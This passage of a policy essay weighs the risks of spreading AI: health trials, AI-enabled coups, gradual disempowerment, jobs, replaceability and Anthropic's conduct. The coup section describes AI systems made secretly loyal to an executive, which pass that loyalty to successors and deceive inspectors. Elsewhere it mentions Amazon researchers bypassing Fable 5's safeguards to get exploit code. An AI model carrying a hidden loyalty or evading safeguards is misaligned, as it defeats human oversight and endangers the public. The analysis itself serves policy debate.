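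However, the trials give only limited support to the claim that AI helps most where care is worst. The trials in Kenya and Nigeria found no clear benefit to patients. Penda's clinics may have had little room to improve, since about 98% of patients in the control group avoided treatment failure, and an earlier computer system had already raised the clinics' compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A weaker clinic might gain more, but it might also lack the laboratory, electricity or trained staff needed to follow AI's advice. The trials also didn't include patients using AI alone on a phone, a day's walk from any clinic. Such patients could benefit most, but they could also be in the most danger from a wrong answer.

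The usual defence that people may take their own risks is much weaker for children. An adult who wants an AI companion can reasonably object to the state interfering, but a 13-year-old may not understand that the sympathetic friend is a commercial product. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 or over, and that those under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission. But parents can't judge the risk well either, because even researchers have no reliable estimate of it.

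Banning children from using AI would also deny them some of its best-documented benefits, since most of the school trials involved people under 18. In Sierra Leone, a teacher chose the topic, pupils worked in pairs, and the class discussed what they had learned, so the pupils had little opportunity to form a secret friendship with the software. A government could welcome AI lessons in schools while banning companion chatbots for the same children, even if both ran on the same model.

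## Whether spreading AI spreads power

A school that gives its pupils an AI tutor gains a useful service but no control over it, because the company that runs the tutor can still change it, raise its price or withdraw it. Brooks and Konwinski favour wider access partly because they don't want a few companies to control the technology. Whether wider access would prevent that depends on how AI could concentrate power.

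### Three routes to a coup

Seizing a country has always taken a lot of help. A general needs soldiers who will follow him, and a president who wants to defy a court needs officials who will carry out his orders, and any of these people can refuse. Of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, hardly any were in mature democracies, where soldiers tend to stay loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to do the same. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI able to outperform the best human experts would make all these people unnecessary, and they describe three ways this could happen.

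A leader can seize power most directly by replacing people with AI systems that obey only him. Suppose an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival country is doing the same. The manufacturer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. If the head of state orders the robots to close parliament, no human soldier is there to refuse. He doesn't need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces didn't intervene.

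AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. Imagine that the chief executive of a leading AI company has replaced most of his engineers with AI. He tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successor. The army tests the final system, finds nothing wrong and installs it in its drones, which behave normally until he orders otherwise. Developers can already train AI systems to deceive users, but Davidson and colleagues say this deception is easy to discover. They think it would be very difficult today to make a prominent model secretly loyal without anyone noticing.

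Finally, a small group could have exclusive access to the strongest AI. This could be dangerous even if the army had no robots and the ministries used no AI. The group might design weapons and build them in automated factories, or plan its election campaigns, propaganda and lawsuits far better than any opponent. Exclusive access would also make a hidden loyalty harder to find, because outside inspectors would have weaker AI than the people they were inspecting.

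### What wider access can prevent

Wider access to AI helps most when the danger is that a would-be dictator has exclusive access, since it gives the dictator's opponents the same help. It is less useful against hidden loyalties. Users won't discover one by chatting with a model designed to behave normally. An inspector needs the model's weights and training data, and ideally the code that trained it. Publishing the weights would let anyone examine the weights alone, but an army would be better protected by buying drones from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's drones couldn't affect the rest. Davidson and colleagues add that the suppliers must not all use the same developer's AI to design their products, or one hidden loyalty could end up in every drone.

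Public access to AI does almost nothing against robots that openly obey one man. A citizen with an excellent AI adviser on her phone could learn that an order to shoot was illegal, but she couldn't stop the robots from following it. Any protection has to come from the chain of command. For example, several officials might have to approve each large operation, or different officers might each control a small group of robots.

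Some ways of spreading AI would even make a coup easier. Obedient robots and AI systems with hidden loyalties are most dangerous once armies and governments rely on AI for much of their work. A country with excellent AI in every home and in its army could therefore be in more danger than a country that has less AI and keeps it out of the army.

### Using AI and controlling it

People who say that spreading AI disperses power may have any of four things in mind:

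| What spreads | What people gain | Who can still overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a closed service | Advice and help with work | The developer, which can change the model, the price or the rules |
| Open weights | A copy that nobody can alter or take back | Whoever owns the computers it runs on, or has a stronger model |
| Ownership of computing power | The means to run models and, on a large enough scale, to train them | Chip makers, and governments that restrict chip exports |
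| A say in decisions | A vote or veto over what developers and governments do with AI | Anyone powerful enough to ignore the vote |

Use has spread much further than the other three. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank, gives an example of how little control comes with it. When OpenAI changed how other programs connected to its GPT-3.5 models, hundreds of applications that relied on them faced costly alterations. The applications' developers had used the models freely but had no say in the change. In republican terms, OpenAI would dominate these developers even if it always treated them well.

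Dependence can also affect what people believe. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which two giant AI companies want to merge. Citizens ask their AI advisers, most of which come from those two companies, whether the merger is a good idea. The advisers argue persuasively that it is. If an adviser with 50 million voters among its users changed the minds of 1% of them, it would shift 500,000 votes. The company would gain influence as more people used its adviser, although each user might feel better informed.

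The market for AI models looks fairly competitive. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that the number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. In three years, the number of developers offering the best quality available at some price has grown from two to eight, and a model usually keeps such a position for only a few months. Customers who dislike one company's terms can therefore often find another.

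There is much less choice further up the supply chain. In 2023, three companies had 74% of the world market for cloud computing, the rented computers on which most AI runs, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation. These figures are old, but in January 2026 Brookings still put the three cloud companies' share at about two-thirds. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Many of the 47 developers may therefore be competing with one another on computers rented from the same few companies, some of which also sell their own AI models.

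The OECD doesn't conclude that this concentration is already harming competition, since harm also depends on how the companies behave. But it cites Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as an example of how early partnerships can give large established firms an undue advantage. Poor countries that get AI as a foreign subscription service can use it but don't control it. The OECD warns that countries which import their AI may become more productive but will be exposed to price rises, interruptions and export controls.

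Open weights give people more independence. They lower the cost of starting an AI business and put pressure on the prices of closed models. However, research that Brookings cites found that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, so they earned about six times as much as open models for the same amount of use. Open models save their users a lot of money, but most use still goes through companies that can change the terms.

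Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, also point out that open models may not disperse power if the best closed ones stay ahead, or if people need capital to profit from the open ones. Suppose a tenants' association and a property company download the same model for a dispute. If the association can afford to run one copy and the company 10,000, the company has much more power despite their equal access to the model.

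### What developers keep for themselves

The public can share only what developers release. Davidson and colleagues note that companies use new models internally for months before anyone else gets them. At the present pace of progress, this may be a modest advantage. But if AI takes over AI research and each month brings as much progress as a year does now, a four-month delay would put the public behind by what is now four years of progress. People who relied on open weights would be further behind still. Giving everyone an older model would then do little to restrain someone who had the newest one.

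Caution about misuse could lengthen the delay before a model's public release. The more dangerous a model is, the stronger the reason to keep it from the public, and the greater the advantage to whoever has it. Access could also narrow inside a company. Many researchers now need the newest model for their work, but if AI replaced them, only a few executives might still use it.

The OECD's figures give some reason to doubt that one company will pull far ahead, since eight developers now share the top positions and leads have been short. But the figures cover only models on sale, so we can't tell from them how strong unreleased models are.

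### When rulers and firms need people less

Ordinary people could also lose power without a coup, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why governments and companies serve people. One reason is that people vote, protest and choose what to buy. Another is that governments and companies need people's work, taxes and military service. This second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there. States built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers.

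AI could weaken this dependence in several steps:

1. AI becomes able to do a job better or more cheaply than a person can.
2. Firms that keep people in the job lose business to firms that don't, so even reluctant employers switch.
3. Less of the economy's income goes to workers. (In the United States, they have received about 60% of it for over a century.)
4. People have less money to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want.
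5. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI companies and less from workers, and they need fewer human soldiers and officials.
6. Governments then lose less by ignoring the public.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded mostly by taxes on AI companies to one that lives off oil. An oil state doesn't need to tax its citizens much, and it can use the oil money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. As a hypothetical example, suppose a government raises $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion of it from ordinary people's wages and spending. If it passes oppressive laws and people respond by working and spending a tenth less, it loses $8 billion. If AI companies pay $90 billion and ordinary people only $10 billion, the same response costs the government $1 billion.

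Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income could keep people comfortable, but it would not restore their influence. The state would no longer need them, even though they relied on it for their living. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the arrangement would depend on governments staying benevolent when they had less reason to be.

In the milder version of their scenario, people are richer than today but have little influence over what the economy produces or what governments do. In the harsher version, industries run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

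Open weights would not prevent any of this, and could speed it up. A free model can replace a clerk as easily as an expensive model can, and small firms that couldn't afford the expensive model could use the free one. The danger here comes from adoption itself, so spreading AI in a way that protects people against a monopoly could still weaken their position as workers. Giving everyone shares in AI companies would help with income, but it would not replace the power workers have because they can strike.

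In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another gradual danger. She is less concerned with whether rulers need people than with whether society can recover from a shock. In her imagined 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Constant surveillance and faked evidence have destroyed much of people's trust in institutions and in one another. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, a blackout that a healthier society might have survived. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that distrust each other fail to cooperate and drift into war.

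Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that countries are now so closely connected that a crisis in one place can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. That is a good reason to expect a larger collapse, but a weaker reason to expect a permanent one, since connected countries can also help each other recover.

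### Jobs and bargaining power

If AI is making people less necessary, the first signs should appear in employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied monthly records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. After allowing for changes that affected whole firms, employment fell by 16% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping a person do it, and employers mostly adjusted by employing fewer young people, not by paying them less.

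These records end in September 2025, before many of today's models existed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'It's not going away'* that in June 2026 Brynjolfsson was working with ADP on a dashboard to track entry-level jobs as new data came in.

A later study, Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), used a large government survey to examine the summer of 2026. They thought this might be the first summer with enough AI in workplaces for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The results held when they included people outside the official count who said they wanted a job. American employment as a whole was still growing in early September, according to Econbrowser's *Business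 Cycle Indicators* (2026).

Both studies can be right. If 16 of every 100 young people who would have become programmers become electricians instead, employment in programming falls by 16% but unemployment doesn't rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say only that their results are consistent with an effect of AI, so part of the fall could have other causes. The evidence so far suggests that some employers need fewer beginners, but not that the economy needs fewer workers.

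However, workers can lose bargaining power before they lose their jobs. Suppose an insurance company earns $10 million a week and its clerks go on strike. The company loses all of that income if the clerks do all the work, but only $2 million if AI does 80% of it, so it can hold out five times as long. The company may still employ every clerk at the same wage because business has grown, in which case employment and pay figures would not show the clerks' weaker position.

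Vincent and colleagues suggest another way for people to bargain. AI companies need new information from journalists, scientists, artists and ordinary users. These producers struggle to get paid, because one person's contribution is worth very little to the companies and information costs almost nothing to copy. If they formed large associations, they could demand money or set limits on how companies use their work. Governments would have to make clear that competition law allows this, since producers who set terms together can look like a cartel. This could work for a newspaper whose reports AI companies need every day, but it would do less for a lorry driver, or for a novelist whose books the companies have already used.

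### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe societies sliding towards catastrophe, with each change reinforcing the next and no meaningful opposition. But people notice when they are losing power, and they organise. Even a false belief can change events. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail. Fear of AI could similarly produce strikes, new parties or bans long before AI could replace most workers.

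The quick backlash against Grok's undressing feature is some recent evidence for this objection. But Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, and reply that the pressures reinforce one another across society. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion, and a country that refuses to replace people may fall behind one that does.

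Another objection is that people can have influence without being useful. Pensioners don't fight in the army, and few of them have jobs, yet politicians in democracies work hard to please them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who also want elections to count, and nobody knows whether voting would still protect people if governments needed almost nobody to work or fight.

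80,000 Hours also takes seriously the possibility that power will stay dispersed without special effort. AI might turn out less powerful than expected, or several companies might stay about equally strong. People who have power now will fight to keep it. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%, so anyone trying to dominate the world would have to gain far more power than anyone has now.

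These are good reasons not to treat the loss of power as inevitable, but they justify more confidence now than later, because strikes and elections work best while employers and governments still need people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a society that waits until the harm is obvious will have fewer means of reversing it. They suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue to support human work. Companies and countries would have a reason to evade such rules because they would cost money, so Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

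### Sharing the technology or sharing control of it

Some people who fear concentrated power want to spread AI itself, so that many people have powerful systems of their own. Others want to keep the most powerful systems few and give many people a say in how they are used.

Suppose anyone who controls a dangerous AI system has a 1% chance of abusing it. If one person controls the only copy, the chance of abuse is 1%. If five people each have a copy, the chance that at least one of them abuses it is 4.9%. If the five share one copy and three must agree before anyone can use it, the chance falls to about one in 100,000. That last figure assumes that the five decide independently. If they are all officials who owe their jobs to the same president, requiring three of them to agree might be no safer than giving the president sole control.

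But the comparison changes if owners can stop one another. Suppose a sole owner who tries to abuse the system always succeeds, because nobody else has a comparable one. With 1,000 owners, the expected number of attempts would be about ten, compared with 0.01 for a sole owner. If each success did the same damage, spreading the system would be safer only if the other owners could stop more than 999 attempts in 1,000. However, an owner with many equally strong rivals would probably do less damage than a dictator. If he did a hundredth of the damage, stopping more than nine attempts in ten would be enough.

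Spreading AI is therefore safe only where defence keeps up with attack, which is why Davidson and colleagues would share political strategy with the public but not weapons research. 80,000 Hours likewise favours sharing the best AI widely "whenever this is safe", and sharing it with several trusted parties when it isn't.

Concentrating AI development can reduce other dangers. A single developer would have no competitors to race against, and fewer people could misuse its models. Davidson and colleagues accept that a central government project might also protect its models better from theft. But a hidden loyalty in that project's AI could reach every ministry and weapon, and no independent developer would have AI good enough to find it. Davidson and colleagues would avoid centralising development unless other risks made it necessary, and would then want courts, legislators and ideally allied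 countries to supervise it.

80,000 Hours warns that giving a government more power over AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power, but easier for the government to do so. Giving legislators from several parties a veto protects nobody if the people running the computers can ignore it. A veto works better if the system physically can't run without several people's approval, or if independent inspectors can check what the system is doing.

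Sharing control of a few powerful systems would not stop the gradual loss of influence either. Even elected politicians who supervise AI could come to rely on it to write laws and explain them. Kasirzadeh would therefore combine central oversight of the most advanced AI with separate bodies that watch particular parts of society and share warning signs. These bodies could notice that courts or power companies were becoming dangerously dependent on AI, but someone would still have to act on what they found.

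Some jobs may be worth keeping for people because people can refuse to do them. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest that armies should use fully autonomous weapons only against foreign forces or rogue AI systems, and have human soldiers respond to any uprising by citizens. A president who wanted to crush a protest would then still have to persuade soldiers to do it.

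## Whether one developer, country or user makes a difference

A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd protects it only if nobody else will fire in his place. People who spread AI often defend themselves with a similar thought: if we don't do it, others will. This is the argument from replaceability, and it depends on how much difference one actor makes:

difference made = harm if the actor releases − harm if it holds back and others respond

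The argument is that one developer, country or user makes almost no difference. Suppose a new model would lead to ten break-ins a month for two years, or 240 in all (the numbers are invented). The effect of holding it back depends on what a rival would release instead, and when.

| If the developer holds back, a rival releases | Break-ins in two years | Effect of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| An equally dangerous model the next day | 240 | None |
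| An equally dangerous model four months later | 200 | 40 fewer |
| A model half as dangerous four months later | 100 | 140 fewer |
| A model 50% more dangerous four months later | 300 | 60 more |

"If I don't release it, others will" is a good argument if an equally dangerous model would appear the next day. That may be true for a developer whose model only matches one that people can already download. It usually isn't true for a leading developer, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, and defenders can use those months to repair software.

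A bolder reply is that a careful developer should release its model so that people don't use a careless developer's instead. This assumes that few people would use the careless developer's model if both were available. That may be true of office workers, but criminals would still look for the model with the weakest safeguards.

Rivals also react to what a leader does. A release shows competitors what is possible and threatens to take their customers, so they may release their own systems sooner. If the leader holds back and explains why, customers and governments may start asking its rivals to do the same.

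Anthropic has applied the replaceability argument to itself. In February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). If five leading developers all think like this, each may be right that stopping alone wouldn't help, yet they could greatly reduce the danger by stopping together. The argument can therefore support seeking an agreement. In June, according to Futurism, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but that a meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories. Its decision in November to delay training its next model suggests that it now sees some value in acting alone.

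### Nineteen days without Fable 5

An American order in June 2026 was a rough test of replaceability. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to vetted partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Formally, the company needed a licence to give them access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

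Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government may have feared that worse bypasses would follow. The government's letter cited the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

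The order left many alternatives in place. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the order didn't cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on June 13, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, and published the weights three days later. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so this substitute would have arrived without it.

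GLM-5.2 was a fairly good substitute for other models in office work. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* compares how well models produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos, and rates Fable 5 at 1,587, Opus 4.8 at 1,356 and GLM-5.2 at 1,266. If these ratings work like chess ratings, Fable 5's work would beat GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time, and Opus 4.8's would beat it about 63% of the time. On a test of how well models train other AI models, GLM-5.2 scored 34.3% and Fable 5 scored 30.7%.

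GLM-5.2 was much weaker at hacking. CAISI tested neither of the suspended models, but the older Mythos Preview had far outscored GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 (40.7%) and Opus 4.8 (38.1%) scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2. The most capable substitutes were therefore American models that the order didn't cover. An attacker might still have preferred GLM-5.2, because CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for this test, which ordinary customers can't do.

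On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

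Ordinary users lost a good product but could switch to one nearly as good. Defenders in allied countries had no comparable replacement for Mythos 5, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted their cyber capabilities. Any benefit from the order is harder to identify, because criminals had never had authorised access to Mythos 5 and 19 days is too short to show whether the order hindered foreign spies.

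Still, the order shows that one government can change how developers behave. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed it, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Anthropic promised to expand officials' early access to its future models. The government had this influence because American companies ran these models on computers they controlled, and it had no such influence over GLM-5.2.

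### When the most confident developer decides

Sometimes "others will" is true only because one of the others has misjudged the danger. Suppose several developers could each publish the weights of a similar model, and that publishing them would be a mistake. If even one developer thinks publishing is safe and goes ahead, everyone gets the model, even if all the others hold back. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

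If ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging an unsafe model to be safe, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Each developer is right nine times out of ten, but the unsafe model gets out about two times in three. With 20 developers, the chance is 88%. These figures assume that developers make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same test, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance would be only 10%. Real developers share much of their research but also run their own tests, so the true figure is probably in between.

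A developer can guard against the curse by treating other developers' restraint as evidence. Suppose it first thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and then gets a safe result from a test that is right 90% of the time. It can now be 90% confident that the model is safe. If it learns that two equally reliable rivals tested the same kind of model and judged it unsafe, its confidence should fall to 10%. But it needs to know why they held back, because a rival's decision to keep its weights private to protect its profits is not evidence of danger.

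The curse also works in reverse. Suppose the model is safe and useful, but ten regulators each have a veto and a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. There is then a 65% chance that someone blocks it. Under a majority vote, both kinds of mistake would be rare:

| Rule for ten decision-makers | Chance that an unsafe model gets out | Chance that a safe model is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release it | 65% | Almost none |
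| Any one can block it | Almost none | 65% |
| Six must agree to release it | About 1 in 6,800 | About 1 in 610 |

These figures again assume independent judgements. There is also no such vote, so in practice a single developer can publish a model and a single government can sometimes block one. A mistaken block is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release. Fable 5 came back after 19 days, though a mistaken ban can last for decades.

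### Taking part without making a difference

Even if someone makes no difference, they may still share responsibility. The philosopher Christopher Kutz gives the example of the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand aircraft took part, so the city would have burned much the same without any one of them. Kutz thinks that each airman still shared responsibility for the destruction because he intentionally took part in it. On this view, the airman was complicit and could not excuse himself by saying that others would have done it.

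A person can be complicit only in something wrong, so complicity can't settle whether spreading AI is wrong. Complicity also comes in degrees. A person who designs a dangerous system bears more responsibility than one who pays $20 a month for a chatbot, especially if the designer knows about the danger and could easily find other work.

QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, began in January 2026. Its organisers call themselves democracy activists and fear that AI companies are helping authoritarianism grow in the United States. *Why Millions are Boycotting AI as Debate Rages Over Its Ethical Use* (Cooper, 2026) lists their complaints, including a $25 million political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emotional dependence on chatbots and the environmental effects of data centres. The campaign grew quickly after OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified American military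 networks. OpenAI replied that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity and that the campaign's claims were misleading. It also said its military agreement ruled out using the models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman thinks a boycott of ChatGPT can work. VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026) calls him one of the campaign's driving forces. He compares it to the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, which targeted one company in one city instead of segregation everywhere. He argues that OpenAI is fragile because it loses money and investors watch its subscriber numbers closely, and that customers can switch to an equally good product in seconds.

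Bregman is right that customers give up little by joining the boycott, but the comparison with Montgomery makes the campaign look stronger than it is. Most of that bus company's customers were Black, yet segregation on its buses ended only after a Supreme Court ruling. By late March, QuitGPT claimed more than 4 million participants, while ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. Not all of the participants had cancelled anything. Farrant (2026) notes that when the campaign claimed 1.5 million, it was also counting people who had shared a message on social media. ChatGPT had 50 million subscribers in March and more than 100 million by December, though it might have had even more without the boycott.

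Customers leave when they prefer another product. ChatGPT's share of users fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January, while Google's Gemini nearly doubled its share. Most of this shift happened before the boycott, so it supports Bregman's claim that switching is easy but doesn't show that the campaign caused people to switch.

A single cancellation could still be worthwhile. Suppose OpenAI would change a policy if 2 million subscribers left, and the number leaving is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3 million. Your cancellation then has a one in 2 million chance of being decisive. If the change would be worth $100 million to the public, the expected benefit of cancelling is $50. But if the campaign has almost no chance of reaching 2 million, the expected benefit is close to zero.

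Boycotting one company is also an odd way to object to the spread of unsafe AI. The law professor Jeannie Paterson told Cooper that the campaign seemed "somewhat performative", because Microsoft's Copilot uses the same language model as ChatGPT, and Claude and Gemini have military uses too. Disliking Brockman's donation is a good reason to move to Claude, but a user who thinks all leading developers are endangering the world would only be paying a different one. A New York Times advice column, quoted by Big Medium, tells a reader morally opposed to AI that refusing to use it will barely affect the companies, and recommends organised political action instead.

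### Employees who leave and employees who stay

Employees are closer to the danger than customers, and usually know more about it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 9, 2026, warning that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Anthropic could presumably find another researcher to do Coxon's job, but an insider who speaks out is harder to replace. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk surged after the resignation, then grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. We can't tell how much of this Coxon caused, and a tenth resignation would probably attract less notice than the first.

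Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Hubinger believes that current models pose little risk and that Anthropic is trying its best, but says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Employees who think this can hardly claim they didn't know the risk if they help build superintelligence. They may still have a good reason to stay if they make the company safer.

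The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a similar choice. A laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons offers a job to George, a chemist who opposes such weapons. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job and push the research further. George should accept if only the consequences matter. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's integrity, because George would spend his working life on something he opposes. An engineer who makes AI models more powerful while fearing the result is in much the same position. A researcher who looks for ways to control those models is in a better position, unless the research mainly gives the company an excuse to develop AI faster.

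Employees can also act together without resigning, and a company would find 500 engineers far harder to replace than one. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies, including 533 at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development.

### A company that warns about what it builds

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, raising more than $81 billion. The day before, critics led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also says that the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for regulation that serves its own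 interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signatories disagree about spreading AI. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) names Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, as signatories. Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute campaigns to stop the race to superintelligence, also signed. Their signatures are evidence that they distrust Anthropic and think its image is misleading, but not that they agree that building advanced AI is wrong.

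Anthropic had already answered some of these charges. It says that it changed its pledges because political and competitive conditions had changed, and that its policy now commits it to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts. It also wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. These replies are reasonable but incomplete, because if every company promised only to match its rivals, none would have to improve first, and equal rules can still favour a rich company that can easily afford to follow them.

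The deeper defence is that others would build advanced AI anyway, so it is better to have a careful company among the leaders. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic. If its safety work lowers that risk by two percentage points and the added competition raises it by one, Anthropic prevents 80 million expected deaths. If the competition raises the risk by three points instead, the company causes 80 million expected deaths. Nobody can measure either effect, and Anthropic has a strong financial incentive to believe the favourable estimate. Each of its rivals can also believe it is the careful one, so the company most confident in its own judgement may move fastest.

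Anthropic can't justify its work just by showing that it makes no difference, because it could still be complicit. If it believes its own warnings, it is knowingly taking part in something that could kill everyone, and it needs good reason to think that its participation makes this less likely. But the warnings are useful to the public. If critics punish a company more for admitting a danger than for denying it, other companies will learn to keep quiet.

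A company that would stop if its rivals did could promise in advance to do so, with outside inspectors checking that everyone complied. The company would lose little by promising if its rivals carried on, and they could no longer use the excuse that it would never stop.

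## How the verdict changes with the risks counted

Even if every developer agreed to stop, they would still have to decide what to stop. Keeping AI scarce would hinder criminals, but it would also leave more power with whoever already had AI. Two people can therefore agree about each risk and still disagree about whether spreading AI does more harm than good.

### The five risks side by side

The table compares harms but not benefits, and its entries are rough judgements. It has no separate column for exporting AI to a new country because such exports take one of the three forms shown.

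| Risk | More people using closed services | Published weights | Institutions handing over decisions | Can people undo the harm? | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Rises slightly | Rises sharply where attackers gain more than defenders; may fall later in software | Rises, because attackers have more to hijack | Stolen money, often; an epidemic, no | Mostly people who never used the model |
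| Misalignment | Rises slightly, partly because sales pay for stronger models | Rises little now, more as open models improve | Rises as agents get more permissions | Deleted files, often; a takeover, probably not | Users at first; everyone after a takeover |
| Everyday harm | Rises roughly in step with use | Rises with use, and old copies keep their faults | Rises, often for people who had no choice | Bad advice, often; a death, no | Users, patients, neighbours of data centres |
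| Power concentration | Rises if most customers depend on the same few firms | Falls, but less if the best models stay private | Rises sharply if armies or ministries share one supplier | Perhaps not, if rulers no longer need people | Everyone outside the ruling group |
| Gradual effects | Rises slowly | Rises slowly, since free models replace workers too | Rises most | Yes at first, but with more difficulty each year | Workers, and later most citizens |

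Someone who fears a dictator more than a terrorist has a reason to favour publishing model weights, but no reason to welcome another billion subscribers to the same few AI services. Someone who fears a terrorist more might oppose publishing the weights but accept the extra subscribers.

The column on undoing harm matters most for the largest disasters. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish disasters that humanity could recover from from three permanent outcomes: extinction, the collapse of civilisation beyond repair, and a future in which people stay alive and even prosper but have no influence over what happens to them. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not evidence for any of these. People live in many places and conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group would survive and adapt. A society could probably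 rebuild after a cyberattack that killed a million people, but a government with obedient robots and total surveillance might never fall.

### A comparison with invented numbers

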